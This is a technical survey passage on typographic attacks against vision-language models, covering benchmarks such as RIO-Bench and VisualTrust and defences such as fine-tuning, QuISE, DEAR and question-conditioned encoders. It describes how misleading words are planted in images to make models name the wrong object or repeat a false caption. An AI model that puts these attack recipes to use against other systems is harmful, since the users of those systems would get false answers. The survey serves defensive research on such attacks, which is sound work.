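RIO-Bench starts from TextVQA, an existing collection of photographs with questions that require reading. Waseda's team kept one such question for each photograph and added a question about an object in it. They also made copies of the photograph with a misleading word written on them. This gives four cases:

| | No added word | Misleading word added |
|---|---|---|
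| Object question | Name the object | Name the object and ignore the word |
| Text question | Read the text | Read the right text and ignore the added word |

In one example, the right answer to the object question is "computer monitor" and the added word is "remote control". In another, the assistant has to read "iMac" and ignore the word "dell".

The object questions are hard mostly because the added word is close in meaning to the right answer. Each multiple-choice question has one right option and three wrong ones, which a program picks from a hierarchy of object categories. One wrong option shares the right answer's immediate category, and the other two are more distantly related. In an invented example, the wrong options for a cat might be "dog", "horse" and "bicycle". The added word is always one of the three wrong options. The program writes it at a font size of 24 to 32 pixels, in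 a random colour, at a random place where it covers no existing text.

For the text questions, a language model proposes a word of the same kind as the right answer that contradicts it, such as "11:00" when the clock shows 1:30. The program finds the words that the assistant has to read, divides the picture into 49 cells, and computes for each cell

$$d = \frac{\text{shortest distance between a corner of the cell's text and a corner of the key text}}{\text{length of the picture's diagonal}}$$

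It then sorts the cells by *d* into three groups. Waseda's team discarded the nearest group because even people often could not tell which of two neighbouring texts the question meant. The middle group gives the hard cases and the farthest group the easy ones.

An added word in RIO-Bench is always wrong, so the object questions do not include a case like the jar of white crystals, where a label is the best evidence of what the object is.

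### How six assistants did

The table gives accuracy on the 3,166 test photographs. The object columns are for multiple-choice questions, and the attacked columns are averages across difficulty levels.

| Assistant | Object, clean | Object, attacked | Text, clean | Text, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, 7 billion parameters | 93.5% | 73.7% | 49.5% | 45.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13 billion | 92.5% | 68.3% | 54.5% | 49.7% |
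| SmolVLM, 2 billion | 92.1% | 51.3% | 72.3% | 66.3% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 11 billion | 95.5% | 59.2% | 65.5% | 56.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | 96.9% | 65.9% | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion | 96.1% | 72.4% | 84.0% | 78.9% |

A misleading word lowered accuracy by 20 to 41 points on object questions, but only by 4 to 9 points on text questions. Words close in meaning lowered accuracy the most, as the odds rule would predict. Qwen2.5-VL chose the right object in 71.5% of pictures with a word distant in meaning and 58.0% of those with the closest one. The position of the distracting text mattered much less. For the four newer models, accuracy differed by at most 1.6 points between hard and easy positions, although Waseda and colleagues conclude that assistants attend too much to nearby distractors.

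The models that read text best were not the most easily misled by it. Qwen3-VL reads about as well as Qwen2.5-VL, but its score on questions about objects fell seven points less when the image contained misleading text. SmolVLM reads less well than both, and its score fell the most.

RIO-Bench also has an open-ended version, in which the assistant lists the objects in the picture. A text encoder finds the five class names closest to the assistant's answer. The answer gains a point if a correct class is among the five and loses a point if the attack word is. Qwen2.5-VL's score fell from 59.6 on clean pictures to 26.0 on attacked ones, and Llama's fell from 57.6 to 13.0.

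These drops probably overstate the problem. "Dog" may well be among the five names closest to "cat", so an assistant could lose a point for a word it never mentioned. The scores after training also suggest this. After training, added words barely affected Qwen2.5-VL's multiple-choice score, but its open-ended score was still about 15 points lower with the closest words than with the most distant ones.

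### Prompting and two kinds of training

Waseda's team compared three remedies. The first is a two-stage prompt that Cheng and colleagues had used to reduce LLaVA-1.5's errors. It has the assistant describe colours, shapes and composition before answering. The other two each fine-tune the assistant on 16,000 examples. Ignore-only training uses only object questions with a misleading word, while mixed training uses 8,000 of these and 8,000 text questions with a distracting word.

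Both kinds of training use LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to them. A weight matrix *W* becomes

$$W' = W + BA$$

where *B* has only 16 columns and *A* only 16 rows. A typical matrix in the smaller LLaVA's language model is 4,096 × 4,096, or about 16.8 million numbers, and the correction to it has about 131,000. Training this LLaVA took two and a half hours on one graphics processor.

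| Assistant and remedy | Object, clean | Object, attacked | Text, clean | Text, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, 7 billion: none | 93.5% | 73.7% | 49.5% | 45.1% |
| Two-stage prompt | 86.1% | 71.4% | 46.1% | 42.1% |
| Ignore-only training | 97.6% | 98.1% | 30.3% | 22.6% |
| Mixed training | 97.4% | 97.9% | 53.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion: none | 96.9% | 65.9% | 84.6% | 78.1% |
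| Two-stage prompt | 96.6% | 76.1% | 71.4% | 68.4% |
| Ignore-only training | 98.4% | 99.0% | 80.9% | 72.8% |
| Mixed training | 98.0% | 98.5% | 84.3% | 85.3% |

Measuring only object recognition would not have distinguished ignore-only training from mixed training for LLaVA. Ignore-only training raised accuracy on object questions under attack from 73.7% to 98.1%, and mixed training came within 0.2 points of that. But ignore-only training lowered accuracy on clean text questions from 49.5% to 30.3% and halved it on text questions with a distractor, while mixed training raised it to 53.3% on both.

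Ignore-only training may not have stopped LLaVA from detecting letters. When Waseda and colleagues asked the trained model about the text "iMac", its attention went to both the real word and the distractor, but it answered "computer monitor". Training seems to have made it name an object whatever the question is. This is a single example, and attention maps are weak evidence of what a model uses, but the answer was an object in all 16,000 training examples, which could explain the behavior.

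Qwen2.5-VL lost much less, 3.7 points on clean text questions. After the same training, the newer Qwen3-VL fell from 84.0% to 68.5%, SmolVLM from 72.3% to 35.4%, and the larger LLaVA from 54.5% to 15.3%. These results suggest that Qwen2.5-VL's smaller loss is not simply due to a stronger model keeping the two kinds of question apart. Waseda and colleagues do not explain the differences.

Mixed training kept clean reading within about one and a half points of the original for the larger LLaVA and both Qwen models, and lowered SmolVLM's score by 3.4 points. Llama's score rose from 65.5% to 81.3%, which is too large a gain to come from brief training in ignoring distractors. The original model probably lost points because it worded its answers differently from the short answers people had given. On four other collections of diagrams, charts, documents and infographics, even ignore-only training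 raised Llama's average from 53.6 to 64.5, though nothing in that training could have improved its reading.

On the same four collections, mixed training nearly preserved the other models' ability to read text. The smaller LLaVA went from 29.0 to 29.7, Qwen2.5-VL from 85.1 to 84.7, and the larger LLaVA from 32.7 to 30.2.

The two-stage prompt helped four of the assistants on attacked object questions but lowered Qwen3-VL's accuracy from 72.4% to 64.0%. On Cheng's own test pictures, it raised the larger LLaVA from 48.5% to 73.3% and lowered the smaller one from 62.2% to 58.3%. It also worsened reading in every model except Llama, as expected of a prompt that directs attention to colours and shapes. A system could use it only for object questions, but would need a way to sort the questions first.

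### Ignoring the word, or ruling it out

After training, some assistants did better with a misleading word in the picture than without one. Qwen2.5-VL with mixed training chose the right object in 98.0% of clean photographs (about 63 errors) and 99.2% of photographs of the same scenes with the closest attack word (about 25 errors). Qwen3-VL and Llama show the same pattern.

An assistant that ignored the word would score the same on both. The improvement suggests that these models still use the word to tell which option to avoid. In every multiple-choice training example, the word on the picture was one of the wrong options, so the rule "never pick the written option" always works. The rule helps most when the word is close to the right answer, because it removes the option most easily confused with that answer.

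The results on Cheng's pictures support the same conclusion. Each question has two options, so an assistant can answer by ruling out the written one, without looking at the object. After mixed training, the smaller LLaVA scored 91.7% on the attacked pictures and 86.3% on the clean ones. The training also lowered its accuracy on clean pictures, which had been 94.9%.

Practice may account for part of this, since every training picture had an added word. The rule cannot explain everything, because scores also improved on open-ended questions, which have no options to rule out. Qwen2.5-VL's score on attacked pictures rose from 26.0 to 53.9. Still, a model that had learned to reject whatever is written would do badly with a jar of salt labelled "salt". Writing the correct name on some of the photographs would expose this problem, but RIO-Bench has no pictures of that kind.

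### Which part of the assistant learns it

Waseda's team repeated the mixed training with the correction limited to one part of the assistant.

| Assistant and part trained | Object, clean | Object, attacked | Text, clean | Text, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, 7 billion: none | 93.5% | 73.7% | 49.5% | 45.1% |
| Encoder and language model | 97.4% | 97.9% | 53.3% | 53.3% |
| Language model only | 97.2% | 97.8% | 50.5% | 50.0% |
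| Encoder only | 90.8% | 83.8% | 41.7% | 38.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion: none | 96.9% | 65.9% | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Encoder and language model | 98.0% | 98.5% | 84.3% | 85.3% |
| Language model only | 97.9% | 98.5% | 83.2% | 84.7% |
| Encoder only | 96.9% | 62.3% | 84.6% | 78.1% |

Training only the language model did nearly as well as training everything. Training only LLaVA's encoder improved the model's resistance to misleading text by ten points but made its reading almost eight points worse. Waseda and colleagues infer that selective text use depends mainly on the language model's reasoning, and that defences which make the encoder less sensitive to text are incompatible with assistants that have to read. One such defence, which Liu and colleagues tested on RIO-Bench, switches off attention heads in the encoder.

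A good reason to expect this is that only the language model receives the question. Half of the training examples push the encoder to pass on less text and half push it to pass on more, but the language model can treat the two kinds of question differently.

The experiment supports the inference less firmly than the table suggests. Qwen2.5-VL's text scores after encoder-only training exactly match those of the untrained model. The correction to its encoder may have changed very little, in which case that result isn't evidence of what an encoder can learn. The case against encoder training would then depend on LLaVA, which was trained with only one size of correction, one learning rate and one pass through the data. A larger change to the encoder might have produced a better compromise.

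The training set also resembles the test very closely. Both use the same fixed wording for the object questions and add text with the same program. In the text questions, the distractor is always white with a black outline, so a model could learn to ignore that style of lettering without working out which text the question is about. Only the language model receives the answer options, so if the models rule out the written option, the language model must be the part that does it. That would favour the language model in this comparison even if another part is better placed to handle text in real scenes.

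*When Text Hijacks Vision* (Qi, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result with video. Its test lays a false statement over a clip and then asks a four-option question. For instance, a clip of someone securing wooden beams carries the statement that a person is cutting metal. On clips from one collection, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 27.8% of the questions correctly. Fine-tuning only its language model raised this to 31.0%, and adding a step-by-step prompt raised it further, to 55.9%.

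Their own system reached 77.1%. It runs two encoders side by side, one specialised in text and one meant to represent the scene, and passes on three vectors for each selected patch: the text vector, the scene vector, and the difference between them. Modules inserted halfway through the language model use the difference to detect a conflict. The system learned from clips in the same collection, and it did less well on two others, at 42.6% and 52.7%, where Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 60.1% and 61.9%. (One row of the published results is almost identical for two of the collections, which looks like a copying error, so the exact figures need some caution.)

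Qi and colleagues kept both encoders frozen and trained only the components that come after them. Their result therefore doesn't favour removing text from the encoder either. It suggests that fine-tuning a language model may not be enough if it receives the text and the scene mixed together, and that separating them beforehand helps. Both sets of experiments also leave out encoders that receive the question, such as the one Mao and colleagues built, which can be instructed to represent either the picture or its text.

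### Changing the text before the assistant answers

Fine-tuning requires access to the model. *QuISE* (Query-Irrelevant Semantic Editing), which edits the picture instead, does not.

Its developers first altered the attack words in 600 pictures and asked two assistants the same questions. Average accuracy was 57.1% with the original attack words and 88.9% on the clean pictures. Changing the words' appearance with mild blurring, rotation or a new font raised accuracy only to 64.6%, while deleting them or changing their meaning raised it to 86.6%. In another test, replacement words unrelated to the question barely lowered accuracy, whether or not they fitted the picture.

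The assistant itself lists the text in the picture and picks out the pieces that could affect its answer. An OCR program locates those pieces, and another program makes the two edited versions of the picture. The assistant's answer counts only if it is the same for both versions.

Suppose the question is what fruit lies on the table, and the assistant answers "iPod" because the note on the apple has that word on it. In each of the two new versions, the note has a different irrelevant word. The assistant answers "apple" both times, so the system replaces "iPod" with "apple". If the question is what is written on the note, the assistant gives a different answer for each version, so the system keeps the original answer.

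The test combined 8,558 attacked pictures from SCAM, *SceneTAP* and the set by Qraitem's team, in which an assistant helps write the misleading text.

| Assistant | Attacked | With *QuISE* | Qraitem's attacks only | With *QuISE* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | 46.8% | 78.0% | 17.1% | 63.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision, 8 billion | 43.8% | 73.3% | 11.3% | 54.2% |
| InternVL3.5, 8 billion | 33.2% | 63.4% | 4.5% | 39.2% |
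| GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7% | 85.8% | 54.8% | 76.7% |

The method corrected 68% to 75% of the errors caused by the attacks and spoiled about 1% or less of the answers that had been right despite the attack. Prompting the assistant to inspect the picture for suspicious text first corrected only 19% to 29% of the errors and spoiled up to 13% of the right answers. In the unedited results, the danger varied widely between test sets. GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025, correctly named 99.1% of the objects in SCAM's photographs with handwritten notes, but just over half in Qraitem's set.

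Qwen2.5-VL became worse at reading, keeping only 80.5% of its original score on 1,000 clean pictures with questions that require it. This loss is much larger than would be expected from the 1% of spoiled answers, because the attacked pictures rarely had questions about text. Scores did not fall on three collections of aircraft, food and everyday objects.

Requiring the two versions to agree doesn't always protect a correct answer. If the user asks what is in the jar and the program has replaced "salt" on both copies, the assistant may guess "sugar" both times, and that guess then replaces the correct answer. The loss is far worse without the agreement rule, as a single edited version kept only 40.5% of the reading score. Requiring three versions to agree kept 83.2% but corrected slightly fewer of the attacks.

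Mixed training lowered the same Qwen model's score on clean text questions by 0.3 points. The two results come from different tests, and the fine-tuned model was trained on the same kind of picture it was tested on. Even so, fine-tuning is probably the better option for anyone who can do it.

### Captions that may be true

In RIO-Bench and the attack sets that *QuISE* uses, all the added text is misleading. *VisualTrust* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also includes accurate text. It adds captions like those on short TikTok clips to 2,811 videos. Each of the 5,063 questions comes with three versions of its video: one without the caption, one with an accurate caption, and one with the same caption except for a single false fact. In one video a man puts a shellfish on a grill, and the misleading caption says a woman did it.

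The questions are about the recorded scene, and Zhu's team reworded any that the caption could legitimately answer. For example, a question about a price became one about the price on the shelf tag. The table includes six of the eleven models.

| Model | No caption | Accurate caption | Misleading caption | Right answers that switched to the caption's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 90.9% | 96.8% | 70.9% | 23.4% |
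| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92.5% | 98.0% | 68.1% | 26.5% |
| Seed 2.1 Pro | 93.4% | 99.2% | 49.7% | 46.8% |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion | 93.1% | 99.4% | 50.9% | 45.6% |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 89.1% | 98.7% | 47.1% | 47.5% |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion | 83.9% | 97.2% | 47.3% | 44.9% |
| Average of all eleven | 90.1% | 98.5% | 51.9% | 42.8% |

In almost all the new errors, the model gave the caption's answer. Only 0.6% of previously correct answers changed to a different wrong answer. Model size made little difference within the Qwen family, and accuracy without captions made little difference either. For example, Seed 2.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash are nearly equal in accuracy without a caption but 18 points apart with a misleading one.

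When captions are mostly accurate, these models do better by relying on them than they would if they could not read. If a share *f* of captions is misleading, average accuracy with captions is (98.5(1 − *f*) + 51.9*f*)%, which exceeds the 90.1% without them as long as *f* is below about 18%. A model that checked captions against the scene could keep most of the benefit with less risk of being misled.

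The models relied on captions most when the scene was hard to judge. A misleading caption reversed 72% of correct answers about whether an event happened or succeeded, and 65% of those that required a comparison. It reversed 29% of correct answers about an object's identity, and roughly 21% of those about a word or number visible in the scene.

All eleven models wrote out their reasoning, and Zhu and colleagues examined 600 of these written records, taken from three of the models. In 138 of the 300 cases where the model had switched to the caption's answer, its reasoning mentioned a conflict between the video and the caption, and in 119 of those it explained the conflict away. For example, one question asked for the alarm time on a phone that displayed 07:05, while the caption gave 07:04. Qwen3.5-Plus's written reasoning was that the alarm must have been set for 07:04 and was still ringing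 a minute later.

In another record, Gemini 3.5 Flash read the right word on a revolving door but chose the caption's word because it took the question to be about the caption. Some of the errors are therefore misunderstandings of the question, which clearer instructions might prevent. But a written record doesn't necessarily show how the model reached its answer.

The study did not include models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The two-layer lettering test by İncidelen and colleagues did, but it revealed a different kind of error. When the prompt explained how to find the shaded phrase, the Gemini models usually returned a second phrase, but it was hardly ever correct and often unrelated to the right one. The models failed to detect the text, so being better at deciding which text to trust would not fix the error.

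### Noticing a conflict is not enough

Zhu's team built DEAR (Decoupled Evidence Arbitration and Reading) to counter the tendency to explain conflicts away. One copy of the model gets the video and the question, without the answer options, and reports any conflicting evidence. If it finds any, a second step decides which evidence to withhold and masks it in the video. A fresh copy of the model then answers from the masked video, without access to the report. All the steps use the same model, so DEAR doesn't rely on supervision from a stronger one.

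On 500 videos with misleading captions, this raised accuracy from 49.4% to 85.2% for Qwen3.5-Plus, from 47.2% to 82.4% for Seed 2.1 Pro, and from 64.0% to 81.8% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Accuracy with accurate captions stayed at about 98% for all three, so the system did not black out every caption. Asking a model to review its own answer helped far less, raising Qwen3.5-Plus only to 54.6%.

The masking was essential. When Zhu and colleagues kept the conflict check but gave the final copy of the model the original video, Qwen3.5-Plus scored 52.4%. When they masked the video but also passed on the report, it scored 76.4%. The model could detect the conflict and choose sensibly between the two accounts, but it reverted to the caption when it had to answer with the words still visible.

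DEAR needs a model that reads well, because its check compares the caption with the scene. It would probably do worse when the misleading words are part of the object, such as a false label printed on a jar, because masking them also hides some of what the model has to examine. Zhu's team removed every question that a caption could properly answer, so the test doesn't measure how often DEAR would mask a caption the user was asking about.

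## Encoders that are told what to look for

DEAR masks captions in videos to stop a model from relying on them. The mask would be unnecessary if the encoder could supply the written words only when a user asks about them. Researchers have tried to do this by splitting a finished embedding in two and, more recently, by giving the encoder the question along with the picture.

### What a mirror does to text

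Mirroring a photograph of a dog leaves the dog recognizable, but mirroring a word makes it hard to read. *CLIP in Mirror* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) found the same difference in CLIP's embeddings. Across ten collections of photographs, the average cosine similarity between a picture and its mirror image was 0.985. Adding a word to each photograph before mirroring it lowered the average to 0.823.

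Their method, MirrorCLIP, uses this difference to split an embedding, and it needs no training:

1. CLIP's encoder computes an embedding *X* of the picture and an embedding *X*<sup>f</sup> of its mirror image, each a list of 512 numbers.
2. The program compares the two lists position by position. If a number changes sign, the program marks that position as textual. It marks all other positions as visual.
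3. It combines the two lists into a textual embedding and a visual one:

$$X_{\text{text}} = X \odot M_t + (X - X^f) \odot M_v, \qquad X_{\text{visual}} = X^f + X \odot M_v$$

Here *M*<sub>t</sub> is 1 at the textual positions and 0 elsewhere, *M*<sub>v</sub> is the reverse, and ⊙ multiplies two lists position by position.

In an invented example with three-number embeddings, an apple with a note on it has the embedding (0.6, 0.2, 0.5), and its mirror image has (0.6, 0.1, −0.1). Only the third number changes sign. The textual embedding is (0, 0.1, 0.5) and the visual one is (1.2, 0.3, −0.1). The first number, which is the same in both images, becomes zero in the textual embedding and doubles in the visual one.

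The table shows results for a Base-size CLIP. The first column is an average over the ten collections, and the other two are averages over three sets of photographs with real notes.

| Embedding used | Objects, clean | Objects, with notes | Words on the notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.6% | 47.4% | 36.4% |
| Mirror image only | 61.4% | 70.3% | 0.6% |
| MirrorCLIP, visual | 62.0% | 68.7% | 5.3% |
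| MirrorCLIP, textual | 3.5% | 1.2% | 72.5% |

When the team added three sets with computer-written words, average recognition of the attack words rose from 39.32% to 73.95%. The encoder chose each word from a list of class names, which is easier than transcribing a note.

Flipping the photograph alone protected the object label slightly better than the full MirrorCLIP method did, but flipping fails if the writing is already reversed. On mirrored attack pictures, it lowered accuracy to 37.6%, the level of the undefended encoder, while MirrorCLIP's visual embedding scored 50.3%. MirrorCLIP also works less well on words such as "mom" and "noon", which look nearly the same in a mirror. It raised object accuracy by only 5 points on pictures with such words, compared with 14 points for other palindromes.

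MirrorCLIP keeps the ability to read, and a search engine could store both embeddings of each picture and pick one later. However, the method doesn't make that choice, so the user has to decide whether the task is about words or objects. A wrong choice can greatly reduce accuracy, since the textual embedding is almost useless for recognizing objects. The visual embedding also discards true labels along with false ones, so it would be a poor choice for telling salt from sugar.

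### Several right answers for one picture

The apple with the note is one case of a wider problem, which is that a picture can have several correct labels. A photograph of someone standing by a building with the word "note" on it can correctly be labelled "building", "stand" or "note". In *Task Bias in Vision-Language Models*, Menon, Chandratreya and Vondrick (2022) collected photographs with correct labels of different kinds, including about 175,000 with both an object label and a transcription of some text in the scene. They checked which label CLIP placed closer to the picture.

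On the test photographs, CLIP chose the label for the object 50.3% of the time and the label for the text 49.7%. But on a single picture it usually strongly favored one label, and the researchers could not predict which. Sometimes it favored the text even when that was only a few small letters in a large scene. The researchers call this task bias, and they describe a typographic attack as a way of exploiting it.

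Stating the task in the labels did not reliably help. Labels such as "This is a photo of text that reads ..." made CLIP choose the text 11% more often, but labels meant to favour objects made it choose the object 9% less often. Azuma and Matsui later had more success with a learned prefix, so the hand-written wording may have been part of the problem.

Menon and colleagues then trained one extra vector per task and fed it to the image encoder alongside the patches, without changing CLIP's own weights. CLIP matched 99.5% of pictures to the object label when given the vector for objects, and 99.2% to the text when given the vector for text.

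These scores may overstate how well the method works. Most words on signs are not names of objects, so a vector that moved every embedding towards object names in general would do well on this test. It would not help against an attack in which the written word is the name of an object. For photographs with misleading notes, the study provides only maps of the encoder's attention, in which attention shifts between the note and the object. In a separate test in which CLIP chose among many object names, the study's vector raised accuracy from 20.5% to 27.5%.

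### Putting the question into the encoder

Deriving the vector from a sentence lets the user write new requests, which a vector trained for one task can't handle. Ganz, Kittenplon and colleagues (2024), in *Question Aware Vision Transformer for Multimodal Reasoning*, built the user's question into an assistant's image encoder in this way and reported that it helped with text in scenes.

*FocalLens* (Hsieh, Vasu and colleagues, 2025) did something similar for a plain CLIP encoder, using about 150,000 examples of pictures with instructions and responses. In a toy test of finding pictures of objects with the same colour, ordinary CLIP scored 57 out of 100 because it grouped them mainly by shape. The new encoder, instructed to attend to colour, scored 87. It also improved slightly on shape, but it was hardly better at reading. On the text questions in MMVP, a test built from pairs of similar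 pictures, its score rose from 20.0% to 26.7%, which is one more pair out of 15.

LIVE, the encoder that Google's Mao and colleagues built, uses far more data. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash write questions and answers about each training photograph in ImageNet. This produced about 16.4 million triples of picture, question and answer, or roughly a dozen per photograph. Typical questions are about what a child is wearing or which character is on a mug.

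The starting point is a SigLIP or SigLIP 2 model. Its text encoder, which stays frozen, turns the question into an embedding. One new layer converts this into vectors of the same width as the patch vectors, and the vision transformer receives them in front of the patches. Its attention heads can then combine the question with the picture in every layer. The text encoder separately turns the answer into an embedding, and training moves the picture's embedding towards it. For picture and question *i* and answer *j*, the loss is

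$$\ell_{ij} = \log\left(1 + e^{-y_{ij}\,(t\, z_i \cdot a_j + b)}\right)$$

where *z*<sub>i</sub> is the picture's embedding given the question, *a*<sub>j</sub> is the answer's embedding, and *y*<sub>ij</sub> is 1 if the two belong together and −1 if they don't. Training also adjusts the numbers *t* and *b*.

Suppose the apple with the note appears twice in training, once with the question "What fruit is this?" and once with "What does the note say?". The first embedding should be close to "apple" and the second close to "iPod". An encoder that gave the same embedding both times could not match both answers well, so using the question lowers the loss. Each question gets its own embedding of the image, which avoids the limit of a single fixed one.

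Some of what LIVE learns carries over to new kinds of question. Mao and colleagues trained a Base-size version without questions about spatial layout, text or symbols. When tested on such questions, it still picked the right answer from 1,000 candidates 82.5% of the time. A version trained on every kind of question scored 86.9% on the full range. Gemini also wrote the test questions and reference answers, so these figures measure agreement with Gemini.

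The best-known result, a gain of 34 points on MMVP, is probably inflated because LIVE seems to have been scored more leniently than the other encoders. Its scores are multiples of 1/30, which suggests that it got credit for each picture separately, so guessing would be right half the time. The other encoders' scores are multiples of 1/15, which suggests that they had to get both pictures in a pair right, and guessing would do that only a quarter of the time.

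### How well LIVE reads and ignores on request

In two tests of selective text use, reported in an appendix, Mao and colleagues wrote the name of a wrong category on ImageNet photographs. The encoder had to identify the word in the first test and the object in the second, for which LIVE received the instruction "Ignoring text, what is the object?"

| Encoder | Word, when asked for it | Object, clean | Object, with a wrong word | Fall |
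|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2 | 10.48% | about 82.5% | 48.31% | about 34 points |
| LIVE | 38.99% | 68.18% | 51.48% | about 17 points |

The clean figures are only a rough guide. SigLIP 2's own developers reported its figure, for a slightly smaller version of the encoder. LIVE's figure was obtained with a different instruction, "Classify the main object", and possibly with a version built on the original SigLIP.

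A wrong word in the picture lowers LIVE's accuracy about half as much as SigLIP 2's. But LIVE starts about 14 points lower, so it is only 3 points ahead when the wrong word is present. If most pictures carry no misleading text, SigLIP 2 is the better classifier. Reading improved much more, although LIVE still missed the word in six out of ten pictures.

MirrorCLIP did at least as well as LIVE on its own ImageNet pictures with added words, using an older, much smaller encoder and no training. It recognised 64.1% of the words and 52.7% of the objects, and its accuracy on pictures without added words stayed at 62%. The two studies used different lettering, so the comparison is loose, but LIVE's figures are clearly not the best an encoder can do.

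The instruction to ignore text may have had so little effect because of its wording. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the text encoder may handle negation poorly, and an embedding of "Ignoring text" may still direct the image encoder towards text. The training data may also be responsible, because ImageNet photographs rarely contain a word that contradicts the object, so LIVE was trained on few such conflicts. Repeating the attack test with the instruction "Classify the main object" would help to separate these explanations.

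LIVE's attention maps look more impressive than its scores. For an apple labelled "iPod", attention falls on the label when the instruction mentions text and on the apple when it mentions fruit, but this is only one picture.

### Whether general recognition has to suffer

LIVE's clean accuracy depends heavily on the instruction. It is 49.32% without one, almost 19 points lower than with the best wording, which the team found by having Gemini generate and refine instructions.

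The loss of general recognition may come from how LIVE was trained, because training changed all the weights of its vision transformer. FocalLens, with much less training, did better than CLIP at finding pictures of the same class. It averaged 55.3 to CLIP's 51.0 on groups of ImageNet categories, and 55.1 to CLIP's 53.4 on flowers, cars, aircraft and food, though it scored lower than CLIP on flowers and aircraft.

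Ruthardt, Gaur and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Visual Representations*, avoided the risk by freezing the original encoder. Their system, SteerViT, adds small layers between the existing ones, through which the patch vectors can draw on the words of an instruction. At each such layer, the patch vectors *Z* become

$$Z' = Z + \tanh(\omega\alpha)\,\hat{Z}$$

where *Ẑ* is what the patches draw from the instruction and α is a strength that the layer learns. The user sets ω between 0 and 1. At 0 the added term disappears and the encoder is exactly the original one, so a system can keep its general embeddings and steer only when a request calls for it. At full strength, accuracy on fine distinctions such as dog breeds and car models fell only from 89.0% to 87.7%.

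To test the steering, the team added small objects to photographs of kitchens, parks and other scenes, then had the encoder find other pictures with the same object. The unsteered encoder, DINOv2, succeeded only 43.7% of the time because it mostly matched the scenes. SteerViT succeeded 96.0% of the time when given a description of the object and 47.7% when given a description of the wrong object. The wrong description therefore removed nearly all the benefit, but SteerViT still did no worse than DINOv2.

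None of the added objects tested reading, and DINOv2 reads poorly anyway. Ruthardt and colleagues also fitted their layers to SigLIP, which can read, and success on the same test rose from 38.3% to 91.3%. Nobody has reported how that version handles a misleading note. SteerViT learns by marking the patches that show what the instruction describes, so "the fruit" and "the writing on the note" would be natural instructions to try.

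### Inside an assistant

Meta's *Text-Guided Semantic Image Encoder*, or TIE (Thirukovalluru, Han and colleagues, 2025), is the most carefully controlled test of a question-conditioned encoder in an assistant. The researchers continued training two copies of the same assistant on identical batches, but only one copy's encoder received the question. In both copies, they trained the encoder and projector and kept the language model frozen. The last column shows the question-conditioned encoder's results when it received a general request to summarise the picture, while the language model still received the real question.

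| Test | Ordinary encoder | Encoder with question | Encoder with general request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 68.6 | 73.9 | 71.3 |
| Infographics | 33.9 | 37.3 | 35.8 |
| Text recognition | 64.7 | 66.4 | 65.8 |
| Text in photographs | 72.6 | 72.6 | 72.0 |
| Average of eight tests | 60.5 | 62.0 | 61.5 |

The question helped most on dense pages and not at all on text in photographs. Each picture, whatever its size, had to fit into 256 visual tokens. An encoder given the question can use those tokens for the relevant line of an invoice, whereas a shop sign probably fits with or without the question. When the team allowed up to eight times as many tokens, the average advantage shrank to 0.9 points. Replacing the question with a meaningless string of the same length removed the gain, so the extra computation alone doesn't explain it.

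TIE therefore offers a reason unrelated to attacks for telling an encoder what to look for. The study didn't include misleading words, and an encoder that concentrates on whatever matches the question might even give more weight to a note that looks like an answer.

### Giving up one reusable embedding

An ordinary encoder processes each picture once, and every later query can use the stored embedding. LIVE has to encode the picture again for each new question. If a search engine had ten million pictures and an encoder that handled 1,000 a second (made-up but plausible numbers), each query would take almost three hours. With stored embeddings, the search engine would only have to compare vectors.

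A search engine can reduce this computation by using stored embeddings to find the hundred best matches, then processing only those pictures again with the query. ELIP, which Ruthardt and colleagues mention among related systems, uses a text-guided encoder for this second stage. But the second stage can't recover a picture of a labelled apple that isn't among those hundred.

For an assistant that answers one question about one picture, TIE adds little overhead. It took 0.16 seconds per example instead of 0.15, and used about 18% more memory. With four image tiles, it was faster than the ordinary encoder with eight and scored slightly higher. The overhead grows in a conversation, because each new question about the same picture requires another pass through the encoder. Using the general request in the table avoids these extra passes and keeps two-thirds of the average gain.

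A system could also store the patch vectors and apply the instruction afterwards. Ruthardt and colleagues tested a version of SteerViT that receives the text only after the last layer of the original encoder. With DINOv2, this version found the added objects 93.3% of the time, nearly as often as the full system, but it was much worse at telling one particular mug from other mugs. With SigLIP, it found the added objects 75.4% of the time, against 91.3% for the full system. So some details are easier to recover if the encoder receives the instruction early. Storing the patch vectors would also take more space, since a picture 336 pixels wide has 576 of them in place of one embedding.

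### Encoder or language model

A developer can write the instruction once and test it for a classifier with a fixed purpose. A search for "iPod" is harder because the user might want the device or the word. Someone who asks "What is in this jar?" hasn't said whether the encoder should trust the label, and answering "Does the label match the contents?" requires both the text and the object. An instruction that only turns text on or off, like the choice between MirrorCLIP's two embeddings, would fail on the last question. It is still more flexible than gated head suppression, which reacts to lettering regardless of what the user wants to know.

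A language model that receives information about both can compare them, and in RIO-Bench, training the language model alone worked nearly as well as training the whole assistant. On present evidence, it is safer to leave the decision to the language model. But the comparison has been uneven, because the encoders in RIO-Bench never received the question, and TIE's language model was frozen and was never given an attack.

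A fair experiment would start from TIE's matched design and train four versions of one assistant on the same examples:

| Version | Encoder receives the question | Part trained |
|---|---|---|
| A | No | Language model |
| B | Yes | Encoder |
| C | Yes | Both |
| D | No | Both |

Comparing C with D would show what the question adds when the language model can also learn, and comparing A with B would show which part learns the task better alone. The training pictures should include both true and false labels, in many styles of lettering, so that no version can succeed by treating every label as false. The test should use real photographs and cover four kinds of question: naming an object beside a false label, naming the contents of a correctly labelled jar, reading a note, and checking a label against an object. It should also vary the number of visual tokens, because TIE's advantage was largest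 when there were few.

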